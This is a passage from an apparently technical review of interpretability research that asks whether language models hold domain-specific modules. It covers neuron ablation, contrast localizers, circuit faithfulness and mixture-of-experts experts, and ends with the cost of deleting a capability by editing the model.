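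4. Measure the loss of accuracy on the target.

The average loss was 25.9 percentage points when source and target belonged to the same domain and 2.5 when they did not. The domains differed a good deal:

| Domain | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Loss on same-domain tasks | Loss on other domains' tasks | Loss from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
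| Formal | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning raises the average same-domain loss considerably, because its 20 tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the average from 25.9 to 19.1 points. Some of the formal tasks are also very similar, such as the same additions written in digits and in words, and it would be surprising if they did not share neurons. For social reasoning, the difference between same-domain and cross-domain losses was not statistically significant in either direction.

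Han and colleagues repeated the ablations on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, with all three kinds of replacement. Each cell gives the loss on the domain's own tasks, then on other domains' tasks:

| Domain | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6, 0.4 | 6.2, 0.6 | 8.5, 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9, 2.7 | 8.0, 0.6 | 6.2, 0.7 |
| Physical | 14.9, 3.6 | 1.8, 0.6 | 3.7, 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6, 1.5 | 1.9, 0.6 | 1.5, 0.6 |

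The pattern is the same for each type of replacement value, but the size of the loss differs because counterfactual values push the model towards the alternative answer, while means and zeros mostly remove information. With means and zeros, the model kept most of its ability, presumably because other neurons carry some of the same information.

### A weak model and similar wording

Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, so the overlaps might reflect what the problems are about rather than how the model solves them. Han and colleagues checked this by running the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It scored 77% on the language tasks but only 3% to 9% on the three kinds of reasoning. The reasoning scores were well below chance because the model usually preferred the same answer to both problems in a pair. Its lists separated language from everything else but did not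 clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning.

This is decent evidence that the finer division depends on a model being able to do the tasks. But GPT-2 is at least 190 times smaller than the other models, and attribution patching can detect little where GPT-2's preference hardly changes between paired problems. A more closely matched control would compare versions of one model saved before and after it learned the tasks.

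Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best of four similarity measures, which compared the meanings of whole sentences, recovered the domains with an index of 0.39, half the figure for neurons. Sharing a domain still predicted overlap after they accounted for each measure. But the coefficient was much smaller when they accounted for sentence meaning (0.14) than for any of the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47), so wording and subject matter probably explain part of the pattern.

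### Scoring the study against the four criteria

The experiment tests separate modifiability well. Ablating one domain's neurons serves as a control of equal size for ablating another's, and each pair of domains is tested in both directions. Three of the four domains pass clearly. The experiment also gives some support to the sub-function criterion, since ablating one domain's neurons has little effect on the other three domains, though those neurons may have functions that none of the 46 tasks covers.

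Attribution tests domain specificity only indirectly, because it is the product of a neuron's response and the effect of that response on the answer. A neuron that responded strongly to every social problem would still get a social attribution of zero if nothing downstream used its response. A direct test would be to record the activity of, say, the formal-reasoning neurons while the model read problems from all four domains.

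The experiment does not test encapsulation. Language neurons appear from the early layers onwards, while the neurons for the other domains are mostly in the middle and late layers. Han and colleagues suggest that language neurons parse the text and that the reasoning neurons use the result. If so, much information passes between the domains, and nobody has measured how much. One could reword an arithmetic problem without changing its length or answer, copy the language neurons' activity from one version to the other, and check whether the formal-reasoning neurons' activity changes.

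### Locating units by contrast

Neuroscientists find the brain's language regions by comparing brain activity when people read sentences and when they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied this comparison to language models. They used 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, picked the 1% of units whose activations differed most reliably between the two, and set those units to zero. Their units are the coordinates of the running sum to which each layer adds its output, not feed-forward neurons.

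Removing the language units greatly reduced all ten models' performance on language benchmarks, while removing random units had little effect. Without its language units, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" after random units were removed.

Other contrasts worked less well. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard with easy arithmetic to find reasoning units, and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs to find social units. Lesioning these units had the expected effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social inference. A follow-up on 16 models, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), found that removing the selected units did no more damage than removing random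 ones. On one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the units selected for mathematics even harmed social reasoning more than removing the units selected for social reasoning did.

Unlike attribution patching, a contrast measures only a unit's response, which the rest of the network may not use. The social contrast also uses only ten stories of each kind.

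Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, also doubt the language result. Some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and setting them to zero can severely impair a model whatever their function. Hanna and colleagues argue that a contrast in activations tends to select these units. Their objection is weakened by the fact that AlKhamissi and colleagues divided each difference by its variability, so large activations alone would not put a unit at the top. Lesions matched for size of activation would rule the problem out, but random lesions do not, since they may miss the few units with very large activations.

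Even if the language units are genuine, they do not give a double dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without them cannot understand its input and so fails at any task posed in words. Yet removing the language neurons that Han and colleagues identified hardly affected reasoning. Han and colleagues selected a tenth as large a share of units as AlKhamissi and colleagues did, and chose them for specific distinctions, such as singular and plural, at the final position. These may be better described as neurons for choosing grammatical words than as a system for understanding language.

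### Circuits that can do the task alone

Hanna and colleagues set a stricter condition. They looked for circuits, small sets of connections between a model's components that are enough to perform a task when activations from an alternative problem replace everything else. They measured this with a circuit's faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

where m is the performance of the whole model, m_0 its performance when all activations come from the alternative problem, and m_C its performance when only the circuit keeps its normal activations. (This F has nothing to do with the specialisation score.) They added connections in order of estimated importance until F reached at least 0.85.

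They did this in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, for five formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and five functional ones, such as working out who received an object. They then compared the circuits by their shared connections and by how well one task's circuit performed another task.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
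| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One formal, one functional | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

Formal tasks share hardly more connections with one another than with functional tasks, so overlap gives little evidence of a unified language system. Faithfulness does separate formal from functional tasks, though all the values are low. Hanna and colleagues defend faithfulness as a measure of similarity because it gives more weight to important connections, while overlap weights all connections equally.

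Their overlap result is closer to that of Han and colleagues than the two conclusions suggest. The ratio of 0.15 to 0.11 is about 1.4. In the larger models that Han and colleagues tested, the ratio of same-domain to cross-domain overlap was 4.3 for lists of the top 0.1% of neurons, but it fell to 1.4 for the top 5%. Circuits have to include everything a task needs, including components shared with other tasks, and every circuit contained the feed-forward block of every layer. The two studies count different units, so the exact match is a coincidence, but both suggest that the division of labour is clearest among the few most important components.

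How unified a language system looks may also depend on how similar the language tasks are. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports shared units among tasks that all involve grammatical agreement, whereas Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks also included categories of objects and plurals of invented words.

### Separate lists of neurons with several jobs

Researchers often find that single units in language models contribute to several functions, but they have also found separate neurons for separate domains. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the list of neurons for each task includes only those whose attribution exceeds a cut-off. Suppose that a neuron has an attribution of 0.45 for verb agreement and 0.05 for each of 20 other tasks. With a cut-off of 0.2, it appears only on the list for verb agreement, although it contributes to 21 tasks.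 Longer lists overlap more because they include more of these small contributions.

The choice of units to lesion also matters. Each feed-forward neuron applies its own non-linear function to its input, which somewhat favors keeping a signal in one neuron. The running sum between layers has no such function for each coordinate, so a signal can lie along any direction. Lesioning whole coordinates would therefore tend to miss subspaces like those Saha and colleagues found for grammar and meaning.

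### Experts as ready-made candidates

Salomone and colleagues found that only one of their six families of experts in mixture-of-experts models passed their full set of tests. Experts seem to be modules already marked out by the architecture, since a router sends each word to only a few of them in each layer, but later work suggests that an expert may be the wrong unit to test.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons inside the experts of six models by how much they contributed to the output, then compared the top 6.25% for different samples of text. Samples from the same domain, such as medicine or code, shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different domains. The neurons for a domain were spread over experts that also served other domains. Even so, 13% to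 23% of the experts held 66% to 83% of the neurons that were among the top neurons for only one domain, and the router favoured those experts for text from that domain.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) takes a different view of the same models, arguing that their experts do specialise, but in narrow operations such as joining fragments of words or handling legal citations, so broad labels like "medicine" hide what they do.

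Lesions of experts are also hard to interpret because so many are harmless. OLMoE uses eight experts per layer for each word, and *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed up to seven of them in one layer at a time. In each of the five layers tested among the first ten, removing seven experts raised the model's average prediction error by less than 0.083 nats. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.155 nats. A lesion in an early layer that spares unrelated tasks is therefore weak evidence of specialisation, because almost any lesion there would spare them.

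### What removing one capability would require

Separate modifiability has a practical use if it allows someone to delete an unwanted capability and keep the rest. The results of Han and colleagues for lists of different lengths in Qwen2.5-32B give an idea of the price. The last column divides the additional loss in other domains by the additional loss in the target domain at each step:

| Neurons ablated | Loss in the target domain | Loss in other domains | Added loss elsewhere per added point in the target |
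|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 0.27 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 0.39 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 0.75 |

The first points lost in the target domain come with little loss elsewhere, but by the last step each further point comes with a loss of three quarters of a point elsewhere. Starting scores were around 80%, so even a loss of 43 points leaves much of the ability in place.

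These figures also come from counterfactual ablation, which needs a matching alternative problem for every input. A permanent edit has to work on inputs without one, so it would have to resemble zero or mean ablation, which lowered performance in the target domain by at most 8.5 points when applied to the top 0.1% of neurons. Removing more neurons would do more damage, but probably to other domains as well as the target.

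It is even harder to remove a narrower ability, such as writing code, while keeping arithmetic. Both belong to formal reasoning, where ablating one task's neurons lowered accuracy on the others by 32 points on average. This sharing makes formal reasoning look like a module, but it also makes the abilities within it hard to remove separately.

A model may also store the same knowledge more than once, or use it differently in another format. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) located experts that a model needed for particular facts and switched them off. This often, but far from always, removed the answer, and it was markedly less effective for facts that the model knew in more than 80% of the languages tested. Zhou and colleagues found that multiple-choice and free-form questions on similar content shared only 35% of their top neurons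 on average, compared with over 60% for two samples in the same format. An edit based on multiple-choice questions might therefore leave the capability intact in ordinary conversation.

An edit convincingly removes an ability only if performance falls to chance on new problems, in formats and languages not used to choose the neurons, while a broad set of other abilities stays within a stated margin. The loss must also persist through some retraining. If retraining on a few examples restores the ability, the edit probably suppressed it without removing much of what the model needs for it.
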